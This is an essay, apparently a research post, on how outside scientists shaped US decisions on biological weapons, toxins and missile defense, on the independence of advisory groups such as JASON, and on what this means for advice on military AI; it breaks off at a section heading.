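Primack and von Hippel write that Meselson took no direct part in the review, though he circulated papers and helped organize a conference during it. In Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson*, Michael Guhin, who briefed Kissinger on the subject, recalls that people in government meetings kept citing what Meselson had told them. At the same event, former defense secretary Ashton Carter said that Meselson was more responsible for the later treaty than anyone else. The event celebrated Meselson's 88th birthday, so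 guests were unlikely to dispute Carter's claim.

### Did the military want biological weapons?

The main rival explanation is that Nixon gave up something the military barely wanted. Some of the evidence comes from Meselson himself, who told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to buy its weapons. Officers couldn't plan an attack without knowing how large a dose would make people ill. Researchers found this dose for tularemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting hundreds of volunteer conscientious objectors and then treating them with antibiotics. As far as Meselson knew, the Air Force still didn't buy the tularemia weapon.

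But the military did care about chemical and biological weapons. Spending on them had reached $300 million a year by 1964. According to a congressman whom Primack and von Hippel cite, the military loaded a germ agent onto planes during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in case of an invasion. Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument" that the United States needed such weapons to match the Soviet Union.

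The best evidence that the military's attachment to a weapon mattered is that in November 1969 Nixon kept herbicides and tear gas, which American forces were using on a large scale in Vietnam. The petition had also asked for an end to the use of both there. He didn't announce a phase-out of herbicide spraying until December 1970. By then aircraft had sprayed almost a tenth of South Vietnam, and a scientific commission led by Meselson was days away from publishing photographs of the damage, which it had already shown to the White House.

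Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon was also motivated by criticism of the Vietnam War and by fear that poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb." Officials may have thought of the second reason without Meselson, but he had been making that argument to them for six years, since 1963.

Meselson and his allies probably kept the issue alive until a president took office who had little to lose by acting on it, and then gave his staff good reasons to act. They probably didn't force a decision on an unwilling government.

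### The decision on toxins

Meselson's influence is clearer in a smaller decision three months later. Nixon's announcement had left it unclear whether the military could keep toxins, poisons made by living things, such as the one that causes botulism. As Meselson remembers it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them all and the State Department wanted to give them all up. Kissinger proposed a compromise that would ban toxins taken from living organisms but allow identical ones made by chemists.

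Meselson (1970), in *What Policy for Toxins?*, argued that toxins were less useful weapons than the nerve agents the United States already had. Nerve agents can act through the skin, so enemy troops have to wear clumsy suits, but a mask is enough to protect them from toxins. Toxins would therefore kill unprotected civilians while hardly slowing soldiers. No country seemed to have usable toxin weapons yet, and the United States could best keep it that way by not developing them first. A toxin program would also keep American laboratories secret, which would make it harder for other countries to believe the germ program had ended.

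Meselson added a section on the president's credibility, quoting a Washington Post editorial that said Nixon could scarcely have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism." In February 1970 Nixon chose the full ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only thing that had mattered to the president. Guhin separately remembers using the botulism line when he briefed Kissinger.

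These accounts are memories from decades later, and the State Department wanted the same outcome. Still, the president rejected the option his national security adviser had recommended and chose another after reading an outside scientist's paper. The decisive argument came from a newspaper, which is a bit awkward for the case for scientific advice. The stakes were also low, and Meselson's account ends with a crude remark that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

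### The treaty and the secret Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, but it has no inspection system. Britain wrote the first draft, and countries began signing the convention in April 1972.

In his toxins paper, Meselson had predicted that after a convincing American renunciation, advocates of biological weapons abroad could no longer argue that the other side was making them. The prediction failed for the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. It signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued.

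Meselson was also slow to recognize this. In 1979 anthrax killed 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials blamed a leak from a military site, while Meselson supported the Soviet explanation that people had eaten infected meat. But he kept pressing for an on-site investigation, and in 1992 he led a team there. They compared where the victims had been with the wind direction and traced the outbreak to a weapons laboratory. Harvard Magazine quotes a former ambassador who called this a classic analysis, and it was honest of Meselson to publish it. Even so, his reputation had lent credibility to the Soviet cover story for about a decade.

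The secret Soviet program doesn't show that Nixon made a mistake, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and so gave up little. Meselson thinks even an unverified treaty helps, because officials who want to cheat must consider what happens if their head of state is caught in a lie. The Soviet leaders presumably considered that risk, but it didn't stop them from cheating.

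### The case against missile defense

Missile defense is a harder test of scientists' influence because the armed services badly wanted it. In 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, President Eisenhower brought outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). According to *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), the committee's advice led him to reject an early antiballistic missile (ABM) system. Kennedy attacked Eisenhower during the 1960 election campaign for not deploying one, but after he won, his science advisers convinced him that the technology still wasn't good enough.

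In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee reviewed a plan to defend against Chinese missiles. The panel warned that China could switch to cruise missiles or submarines, and that the Soviet Union would respond with more missiles and better decoys (Burr, 2000, *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted the panel's basic arguments.

Scientist advisers could no longer hold off a missile defense system in 1967. The Joint Chiefs and leading senators were demanding one, and Nixon was threatening to make its absence an election issue. McNamara brought every former presidential science adviser and every Pentagon research director, past and present, to meet Johnson. All but the current director, John Foster, opposed the system, and Johnson went ahead anyway. When McNamara announced Sentinel, a "light" defense against China, he cited these scientists'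 opposition to a heavy defense against the Soviet Union but didn't mention that nearly all of them opposed the light one too.

Some of the advisers then took the argument to the public. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in Scientific American why even China could get past Sentinel. The system relied on long-range Spartan interceptors to destroy warheads in space. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a decoy balloon travels alongside a warhead and radar struggles to tell them apart. An attacker can also scatter strips of wire that reflect radar, or blind the radar with a nuclear explosion.

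To see why decoys matter, suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and nine convincing balloons. The defender sees 100 objects, so 50 interceptors that never miss and each destroy one object will stop, on average, only five of the ten warheads. The attacker can add balloons for much less than the defender pays to add interceptors.

Balloon decoys fall behind the warheads in the atmosphere, but by then only seconds remain to intercept the warheads. Short-range interceptors called Sprints could still protect a small area in that time, so Bethe did not oppose every kind of missile defense. Time's *The ABM* reported that he called the components "well designed" and accepted using Sprints to protect missile silos, which are small, hardened targets.

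### How the scientists lost a vote and got a treaty

Local residents opposed having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In 1969, Representative Sidney Yates told a congressional hearing about protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. That March, Nixon renamed the missile defense system Safeguard and moved the sites away from cities.

At Senate hearings, former science advisers argued that the system could be beaten and might start a new arms race. They increasingly stressed the first point. Primack and von Hippel think many opponents hoped that technical arguments would win over senators of all political persuasions. This worked on at least one senator. Edmund Muskie said in the Congressional Record that "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" had helped to persuade him. In August the Senate split evenly and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. The result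 was 51 to 50, according to a news report quoted by Doty, in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*

The scientists had lost, but the narrow vote limited what Nixon could build. He wanted twelve sites, but by 1970 Congress would pay only for a few to protect missile silos. The Soviet Union had also decided it didn't want a race in missile defenses. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites, and they cut this to one in 1974. Congress then shut down the American site in North Dakota soon after it opened. Burr calls this the first time Congress independently ended a nuclear weapons program.

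Kissinger wanted to keep funding Safeguard despite its flaws, partly so that he had something to trade. If he was right, a victory for the scientists in 1969 might have made the treaty less likely. Soviet negotiators do seem to have worried that a small American system could grow into a large one, which supports his view. The scientists probably deserve more credit for how little missile defense the United States insisted on keeping than for the treaty itself.

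### What happened to PSAC

The administration didn't consult PSAC about Safeguard until three days after Nixon announced it. Almost all of PSAC's members opposed the system, and officials asked them to keep their views confidential. The officials made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to support a limited version in front of the Senate.

Officials still used the scientists' names. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, told senators that he had talked to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had met by accident at an airport, for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision was unwise. The next year Foster cited a panel's finding that the equipment would "do the job" the Pentagon wanted. Two of the panel's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the committee's chairman to deny that their report had supported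 Foster's case. Contradicting the official in public was the closest thing these scientists had to a remedy for legitimization, and it worked because senators were willing to call them to testify.

In January 1970 a PSAC panel reported that Safeguard would save few American missiles from a Soviet attack. Kissinger wrote on a memo about the report, "we must get PSAC out of strategy." Bell Laboratories, the system's main contractor, told the White House in April that it had serious doubts too. Nixon guessed that the company's doubts really came from its scientists and its fear of bad publicity. He abolished PSAC in 1973. Other groups continued to advise on weapons, including JASON, whose academic members do classified studies for the government.

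Primack and von Hippel found that scientists' public activities had influenced the outcome far more than confidential advice in each of the national controversies they studied. But they chose issues that were already national controversies, and confidential advice has usually failed on such issues. Confidential advice helped delay the deployment of missile defense for about nine years under three presidents. The public campaign against missile defense also depended on former insiders. Senators listened to Bethe and the former science advisers partly because these scientists had seen the classified evidence.

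Advisers can also protect a weapons program from criticism. Vogel's dissertation on American microbiologists and the military describes how scientists who advised on biological weapons helped to control dissent within their field.

### Missile defense after the treaty

The treaty's limits lasted thirty years, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States in June 2002, citing the danger of missiles from hostile smaller states. The military later placed interceptors in Alaska and California. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space and also defend against Russia and China. He estimated in May 2025 that it would cost about $175 billion.

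Physicists are still making much the same objections. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, concluded that few of the main problems of building a reliable missile defense had been solved. Like Garwin and Bethe in 1968, the panel had no power to stop the program, and no treaty now limits it.

### Which of these conditions hold for military AI?

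The scientists had technical authority every time, so it can't explain why they sometimes failed. The other conditions varied:

| Decision | Access to decision-makers | Public pressure for restraint | Military attachment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense, 1965 | Strong | Little | Strong | McNamara took the advice |
| Missile defense, 1967 | Strong | Little | Strong | Johnson rejected the advice |
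| Biological weapons, 1963–67 | Weak | Growing | Fairly weak | No change |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Strong | Strong | Fairly weak | Nixon ended the program |
| Toxins, 1970 | Strong | Some | Weak | Nixon renounced them |
| Missile defense, 1969–72 | Weak in the White House, strong in the Senate | Strong | Strong | A small system and a treaty |

Scientists' access to officials was enough without public pressure only while the issue was not politically contentious. Scientists did limit a weapon that the military was determined to have, but they needed help from Congress, angry suburban residents and a rival government that also wanted limits.

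Alignment researchers have technical authority on how AI models fail, but the next model may not have the fault that a researcher warned about, whereas a decoy balloon in space still behaves as it did in 1968. Objections that apply even when a system works will last longer. Meselson argued that it was a bad idea to show everyone else how to kill people cheaply with anthrax, not that anthrax wouldn't kill them. A researcher could say the same about autonomous weapons that small states or terrorists could copy, though the argument is weaker for these weapons now than it was for toxins in 1970, because several countries are already building them.

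The other conditions look worse. Hegseth has made speed a priority and rejected suppliers' limits on lawful use, so a researcher with access to him would be asking for something he has already refused. Employees of AI companies have protested, but targeting models wouldn't be placed near people's homes, as Sentinel's missiles would have been. The military is also strongly attached to AI in general, with more than a million people using it.

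The military may be much less attached to particular uses of AI. Few commanders would want an AI system to decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons, so they would lose little from a ban on that, as they lost little by giving up biological weapons. The ban also would not affect the AI they use every day, just as Nixon's 1969 decision did not affect herbicides. Countries would have trouble checking whether others obeyed the ban. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program with laboratories and thousands of staff, and software is easier to hide, which is one reason some AI researchers want to work on verification.

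## Can scientists who advise or serve inside defense institutions stay independent?

Nixon abolished his science advisory committee after its members criticized his missile defense system. Advisers who want to keep their posts therefore have a reason to be agreeable. This pressure can lead to capture, in which an adviser or overseer comes to favor the interests of the body they advise or oversee. Capture can happen without bribery or even dishonesty, because people's views can shift gradually without their noticing.

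### How capture happens

The simplest threat to advisers' independence is their dependence on the institution. A cleared adviser sees a drone's test results only while the officials who run the program keep inviting them back. If a harsh report might end the invitations, the adviser may write a milder one, reasoning that keeping their access is worth the compromise. Pay creates the same pressure, though less for a tenured professor who consults for a few weeks than for someone whose whole salary comes from the contract. The government can also revoke a security clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer, and the person can then lose every other classified job they have.

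Officials can also get agreeable advice by appointing people who already agree with them. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, accused the first Trump administration of doing this with the Defense Business Board. Critics may also leave by choice. Suppose a board starts with ten critics and ten supporters of a weapon, and each year 30% of the critics and 10% of the supporters quit. After three years, about three critics and seven supporters remain, and the board's advice has become much more favorable to the weapon even though no member has changed their mind.

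Secrecy makes a loss of independence hard to detect. If a report is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the advisers who wrote it were honest, and the advisers can't explain themselves when an official misquotes them. Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) points out in *JASON past, present, and future* that classified research gets no outside peer review and that the government scientists who do it work in small, isolated communities.

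Advisers can also adopt the institution's way of framing a problem. A military will ask how to make a drone swarm more accurate, and a good adviser will answer. After ten years of such questions, the adviser may have stopped asking whether the military should have the swarm at all. This is probably the hardest kind of capture to resist, because each answer can be correct and useful.

Unlike the other causes, financial interests usually exist before an adviser takes the post, which makes them easier to check if someone requires the adviser to disclose them.

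### How JASON tries to avoid it

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who have advised the US government since 1960. About 20 physicists founded it, and by 2011 it had 30 to 40 members, only half of them physicists. They met for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government agencies. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that works for the government, handles the contracts.

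JASON chooses its own members, and has risked its existence to keep doing so. In 2002 DARPA, which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, told the group to add three people. JASON refused because it thought they fell short of its standards. DARPA stopped funding it that March, and JASON survived because a more senior Pentagon office gave it a new contract in June. Finkbeiner concludes that a government wanting honest advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you." Still, according to the Nautilus Institute, the break left many members feeling alienated and afraid that the Pentagon's attitude would discourage scientists from advising it.

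JASON's members can afford to lose the work. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, or about $25,500 for six five-day weeks, and Finkbeiner writes that they could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. The group itself is in a weaker position because it has no studies to do unless agencies pay for them.

The agencies also propose the questions. JASON works with them to find a suitable study and can turn requests down, but it wants questions with definite technical answers and does not advise on policy. This makes its answers hard to dismiss as political. When the Army wanted a tank gun that would fire projectiles along electrified rails, JASON found that shrinking the gun to fit a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon cancelled the program. Had the gun been feasible, JASON would not have said whether the Army should have it. Officials told Finkbeiner that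 they don't ask JASON unless they really want the answer, which means they can avoid an unwelcome answer by not requesting a study.

### The Vietnam studies

In the summer of 1966, JASON scientists and an allied group of academics studied the American bombing of North Vietnam and concluded that it was doing little to stop troops and supplies from reaching the South. They proposed an electronic barrier. Aircraft would scatter sensors along the supply routes to detect footsteps and trucks, and computers would process the signals to direct air attacks. (The physicist Freeman Dyson, a JASON member, later attributed the work to the allied group, known as JASON East.) Many of the scientists hoped that the barrier would replace the bombing of the North. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had a version built, but the military used it alongside the bombing, which continued until late 1968.

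The scientists had accepted the military's goal of stopping infiltration and offered a less destructive way to reach it. That was reasonable, and perhaps the only proposal officials would have listened to. But the Pentagon had never agreed to the bargain the scientists had in mind, and they had no way to enforce it.

A study of tactical nuclear weapons went better. By Dyson's account, he and three colleagues began it on their own initiative after he heard a retired general suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy guessing. In their report, finished in March 1967, they argued that such weapons would achieve little against forces scattered through the jungle. They also argued that American troops, concentrated in large bases, would be very vulnerable if the other side got nuclear weapons from an ally and copied the tactic. In the worst case, the United States would lose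 almost all its ability to fight in Vietnam.

The report contained no moral argument. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who co-wrote it, later admitted that he and his co-authors had expected its conclusions from the beginning, and that he had ethical reasons for taking part, which they left out. They deliberately used the military's framing to persuade people who would have ignored an ethical objection. Seymour Deitchman, who spent decades as a national security consultant, said that as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the report. It is unclear how serious that talk had been. Weinberg's admission is somewhat awkward for JASON's reputation for neutrality, even if the analysis was sound.

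The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that newspapers published in 1971, revealed JASON's part in the barrier. Protesters occupied Columbia University's physics building in 1972, and in Paris they stopped the physicist Murray Gell-Mann from lecturing. Somebody burned down Gordon MacDonald's garage, and people called Richard Garwin a "baby killer," although neither man was among JASON's hawks. The nuclear study might have helped them defend themselves, but the government kept it classified until 2002. Some members who opposed the war had quit. Others moved part of JASON's research to unclassified subjects such as acid rain and global warming.

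### The Pentagon's attempt to end JASON

In 2019 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, refused to keep sponsoring JASON. On March 28, two days before the existing contract ran out, the Pentagon canceled the competition it had planned for choosing the next contractor. An official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists said the Pentagon instead offered a contract for a single study, without the arrangement that had let other agencies order their own. Griffin's office would not discuss its reasons.

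That April the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, offered JASON temporary work. Members of Congress from both parties wanted a permanent solution. Their letter of May 3, which the Federation of American Scientists also quoted, warned that the Pentagon's decision would deprive other agencies of "sober and sound advice" too. In June the NNSA awarded an eight-month contract for three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). That December the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, probably under a different office. The Pentagon still requested no money for JASON in the following budget, so the House of Representatives added $3 million to cover its overheads.

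JASON had several clients in both 2002 and 2019, but their money passed through one Pentagon contract, so a single unhappy office could threaten work that other agencies wanted. JASON survived each time because other officials, and in 2019 Congress, valued it enough to intervene. A new group without 40 years of useful work behind it might not have had that support.

### Has JASON stayed independent?

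JASON has often given its sponsors unwelcome answers. Finkbeiner credits one of its studies with helping to defeat the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new nuclear warhead. In 1995 JASON found that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without testing them, which cleared the way for President Clinton to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests.

JASON's independence faced a harder test in 2019, when the NNSA rescued the group by taking over its funding. The NNSA wants to resume large-scale production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and has argued that the existing ones are aging. JASON had found in 2006 that the pits in most weapons would last at least 100 years. But in 2019 it wrote a two-page assessment calling for the country to re-establish pit production "expeditiously," according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang,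 2026). The NNSA then used the assessment to help justify its plans. The timing looks bad, though there is no public evidence that the money influenced the advice.

JASON's next full study was much less convenient for the NNSA. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a summary dated March 25, concludes that plutonium in the stockpile appears to be aging slowly and that the problems found so far "do not call into question present weapons performance." It also recommends building the capacity to make pits in case problems appear later. An adviser captured by the NNSA would probably have made the aging sound worse, while one opposed to nuclear weapons would probably have left out the recommendation.

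The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the pit program, requested JASON's summary under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2026 the NNSA sent a copy with both pages of findings blacked out, although the document was marked unclassified. The code on those pages refers to the exemption for internal deliberations, not the one for classified information. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing analysis that ran counter to its program. The NNSA released the summary's text on August 7, but it has withheld the full report, which Congress had commissioned.

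JASON therefore seems much freer to reach its own conclusions than to publish them. The summary carried a notice limiting it to the NNSA and its contractors, and an outside group had to get it released. Finkbeiner estimated that between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified, and JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its studies. The public evidence of its independence comes mostly from the minority of studies that people can read and from disputes that became public. JASON may have been either more compliant or less compliant in its other studies.

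Independence also does not guarantee good judgment. In January 2017 JASON completed a study of AI for the Pentagon, which the Federation of American Scientists described at the time. JASON called AI very important to the Pentagon's missions and gave a useful early warning that engineers had no good way to verify how deep neural networks would behave. But it was dismissive about more general AI, and reported that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats uninformed at best. JASON could take that view without being captured by the Pentagon, because the view was common among academics. A group that picks its own members, as JASON does, can easily pick people who share its blind spots.

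### Advisers with money in the field

Many defense advisers have business interests that JASON's professors mostly lack. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and a national commission on AI from 2018 to 2021. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. His spokesperson said Schmidt had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no indication that he had broken any. He had disclosed his interests to the government, but the filings were not public.

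Defenders of appointing advisers with industry ties usually argue that the people who best understand a new technology tend to work or invest in it, so a ban would leave the Pentagon with less informed advice. This is a serious point, especially when many officials find AI products hard to judge. Boards can also handle some conflicts by having members recuse themselves from decisions about their own companies.

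Recusal works better for contracts than for general advice. Suppose an adviser owns part of a company that gets a tenth of the Pentagon's AI spending. The adviser can stay out of every discussion of that company and still recommend that the Pentagon spend $1 billion more on AI, of which the company could expect about $100 million. The recommendation may well be right, but nobody can tell how much the shares influenced it.

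Public meetings help advisers stay independent, because outsiders can at least hear their reasoning. The Defense Innovation Board held public meetings, but the Pentagon has since merged it with an older board that met in private. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* reports that officials had not said whether the new board would meet in public.

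In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. Their unit, Detachment 201, was meant to advise the Army on adopting technology. The Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit them or their companies. That is hard to do when the subject is how an army should use AI and three of the men work for companies that want to sell AI to the Army. OpenAI also won its Pentagon contract that month, though nothing suggests a connection.

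A scientist who accepts a military commission, unlike one who sits on a board, belongs to the institution and swears an oath to serve. People who see military service as a duty will find this more honest than consulting, since everyone knows where the officer's allegiance lies. But an officer can hardly be called an independent adviser, and an alignment researcher who accepted a commission would have to expect colleagues to treat their public statements about military AI as coming from a member of the institution.

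The largest current dispute is about Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reports that they have 120 days, which would put the deadline in late January 2027. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, note that SpaceX and Anduril could both benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons.

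Three watchdog groups sued on November 2, arguing that Project Meridian is an advisory committee and that federal law therefore requires it to be open and to include a balance of views. *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee* (2026), published by Project On Government Oversight, one of the plaintiffs, claims that more than a dozen other members also have substantial financial interests in the result. The court has not yet tested that claim.

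The Pentagon responds that MITRE applies safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey, a lawyer for the Project On Government Oversight, objects that the Pentagon is trying to pass the committee off as a kind of contractor's service. MITRE also manages JASON, a group of professors who choose one another. Because the same nonprofit supports both that group and a panel led by weapons suppliers, its involvement is a poor guide to whether the advice is independent.

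### What an AI safety version of JASON would need

Alignment researchers could set up a group like JASON to advise on military AI. It would need to choose its own members, as JASON does, but finding them would be harder than it was for JASON's founders, who could recruit from physics departments. Many of the leading alignment researchers work for AI companies that sell to the military, and often own shares in them. University researchers have fewer conflicts but seldom get to examine the newest models from inside. As a compromise, the group could let company researchers give evidence but not write the conclusions.

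The group would also need some members who are not alignment researchers. Alignment researchers alone might study deceptive models in great detail and miss an ordinary problem such as radio jamming. Including weapons testers and military lawyers would make that less likely, provided the group, not the Pentagon, chose them.

Members would need outside income so that they could resign without hardship. The group would also need several sponsors, and JASON's history suggests that each should have a separate contract. If five agencies each paid a fifth of the budget directly, losing one would leave the group with 80% of its money, whereas if all five paid through the Pentagon, losing that one contract could stop all its work. Officials could still avoid an unfavorable finding about a weapon by never requesting a study of it. A small endowment from private donors would let the group start studies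 that no agency had asked for, as Dyson and his colleagues did in 1967.

The right to publish would be the hardest condition to get. No government will let advisers publish classified facts, but the NNSA withheld the plutonium summary even though it was unclassified. A contract could prevent that by requiring that an unclassified summary of every study be published within, say, 60 days, and by limiting cuts to information that is classified or would help someone attack a system. It could also allow members to correct an official who misstates their findings.

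The closest existing arrangement in AI is at a company, Anthropic, which announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. This gives them more freedom to publish than JASON had, since the NNSA could in effect veto JASON's summary until outsiders complained.

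METR's staff may be more exposed to capture in other ways than JASON's members, who go home after six weeks. People who work alongside a company's employees all year may come to see problems as the company does. Bank regulators move their examiners between banks every few years partly for this reason, and METR could rotate its staff between companies too. The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's continued consent. A military could offer similar terms for unclassified work, but for classified work it would decide what counts as secret. Its officials could use a power to make narrow redactions too broadly, so a cleared group would need someone outside the program, such as a congressional committee with clearances, to settle disputes about cuts.

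The Pentagon might not want such a group. The Federation of American Scientists observed in 2020 that demand is limited for the kind of independent evaluation JASON does, and Congress had to force the Pentagon to keep paying for it. Officials would find the "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts that the White House ordered in June 2026 easier to accept because, unless its rules provide otherwise, they will choose the experts, decide when to call them and set the questions.

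## Did outside advisers change how the Pentagon governs AI?

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed ethical principles for military AI. The Pentagon adopted them within four months. It had asked for the board's advice, and the board had access to senior officials and current intelligence on how militaries might use AI. Most critics of military AI have no such invitation or access, so the board's work is a good test of whether people can influence the Pentagon by working with it. Enough time has also passed to see what happened when the Pentagon's leaders changed.

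### How the board wrote its principles

*Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked for the Defense Innovation Board's AI principles in 2018 after a revolt by workers. Google's staff protested against Project Maven that year. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) reported that the principles were partly meant to reassure the public, including potential partners in Silicon Valley. The protesters therefore deserve some credit for whatever the advisers achieved.

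The Pentagon had already promised principles in its 2018 AI strategy and would probably have written some without the board, so the board made less difference than its authorship suggests.

The Defense Innovation Board's consultation was unusually open for defense advice. Its *AI Principles* describes a 15-month study with two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables. Participants included prize-winning AI researchers, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. More than 100 experts contributed, and members of the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. The board also tested its draft in a classified session and in an exercise with realistic scenarios.

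It proposed five principles, for combat and non-combat systems alike:

- Responsible: people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and for the results.
- Equitable: the Pentagon should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts should understand how a system works and how engineers built it, with methods, data sources and design records that others can audit.
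- Reliable: each system should have a well-defined area of use, and the Pentagon should test its safety, security and robustness in that area for as long as the system exists.
- Governable: a system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic safeguards should be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways.

The last two principles cover much of what alignment researchers work on. But none of the five forbids any use of AI, and the board wrote that it did not intend to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities. It also called the Pentagon "a deeply ethical organization," based on three years of working with the department. A critic could take this as a sign that the department had captured the board, though the members may simply have liked the people they met.

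Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020, with some changes that made the commitments firmer but their content a little weaker. The adopted text uses "will" where the board had written "should." But it commits the Pentagon to testing for "effectiveness" rather than "robustness," the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. The board had also singled out "escalatory" behavior, such as a drone firing in a way that widens a conflict, as a reason to shut a system down. The adopted text refers only to unintended behavior.

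### Turning principles into procedures

The board made twelve recommendations for carrying out the principles, including a senior steering committee, better testing and a ranking of AI uses by risk. Four assigned work to the Joint AI Center, a Pentagon office. Schmidt, the board's chair, said the board had played "a little bit of a role" in suggesting that office, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. In 2022 the Pentagon folded the center into a new Chief Digital and AI Office.

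Under President Biden, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks told the department in 2021 to put the principles into practice, and a Responsible AI strategy and implementation plan followed in 2022. According to the Department of the Air Force, the plan covers governance, workforce development, collaboration, and the management of AI systems throughout their lives. In late 2023 the Chief Digital and AI Office published a toolkit to help project teams work through questions about a system's risks. The toolkit was optional, so a program could ignore it and still field its system. That makes its position weak by the test Biddle and colleagues propose for ethics offices.

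In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not properly defined or identified its AI workforce. Without buying guidance, it is hard to hold a program to the Pentagon's five AI principles. These audits did not examine whether the principles had changed any particular system, and it is hard to find a public example of a weapon that the Pentagon delayed or redesigned because of them.

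### The directive on autonomous weapons

The directive on autonomy in weapons had more force than the toolkit because it requires senior approval for most new autonomous weapons. But it was not the board's idea. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, more than six years before the board finished its principles.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and wrote the AI principles into it, which is the best evidence that the board's advice made it into a rule officials had to follow. The revision also set up a senior oversight group. But Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change," Breaking Defense (2023) reported. He said the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that the timing came from "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy."

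Horowitz also acknowledged the directive's limits. It doesn't prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research. It is also poorly suited to software that recommends targets to people. If a person approves each strike, the weapon may not count as autonomous, and the senior reviews may never happen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software itself as a weapon system, because it may combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike.

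NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Early in that war the United States struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military facility. There is no public proof that AI caused the error, but investigators could find out much more easily whether it did if the software met the board's standard of traceability.

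Outsiders also can't check how well the reviews work. When asked about reviews under the directive, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The reviews may have stopped some dangerous weapons, or they may have approved everything.

### The reversal of 2026

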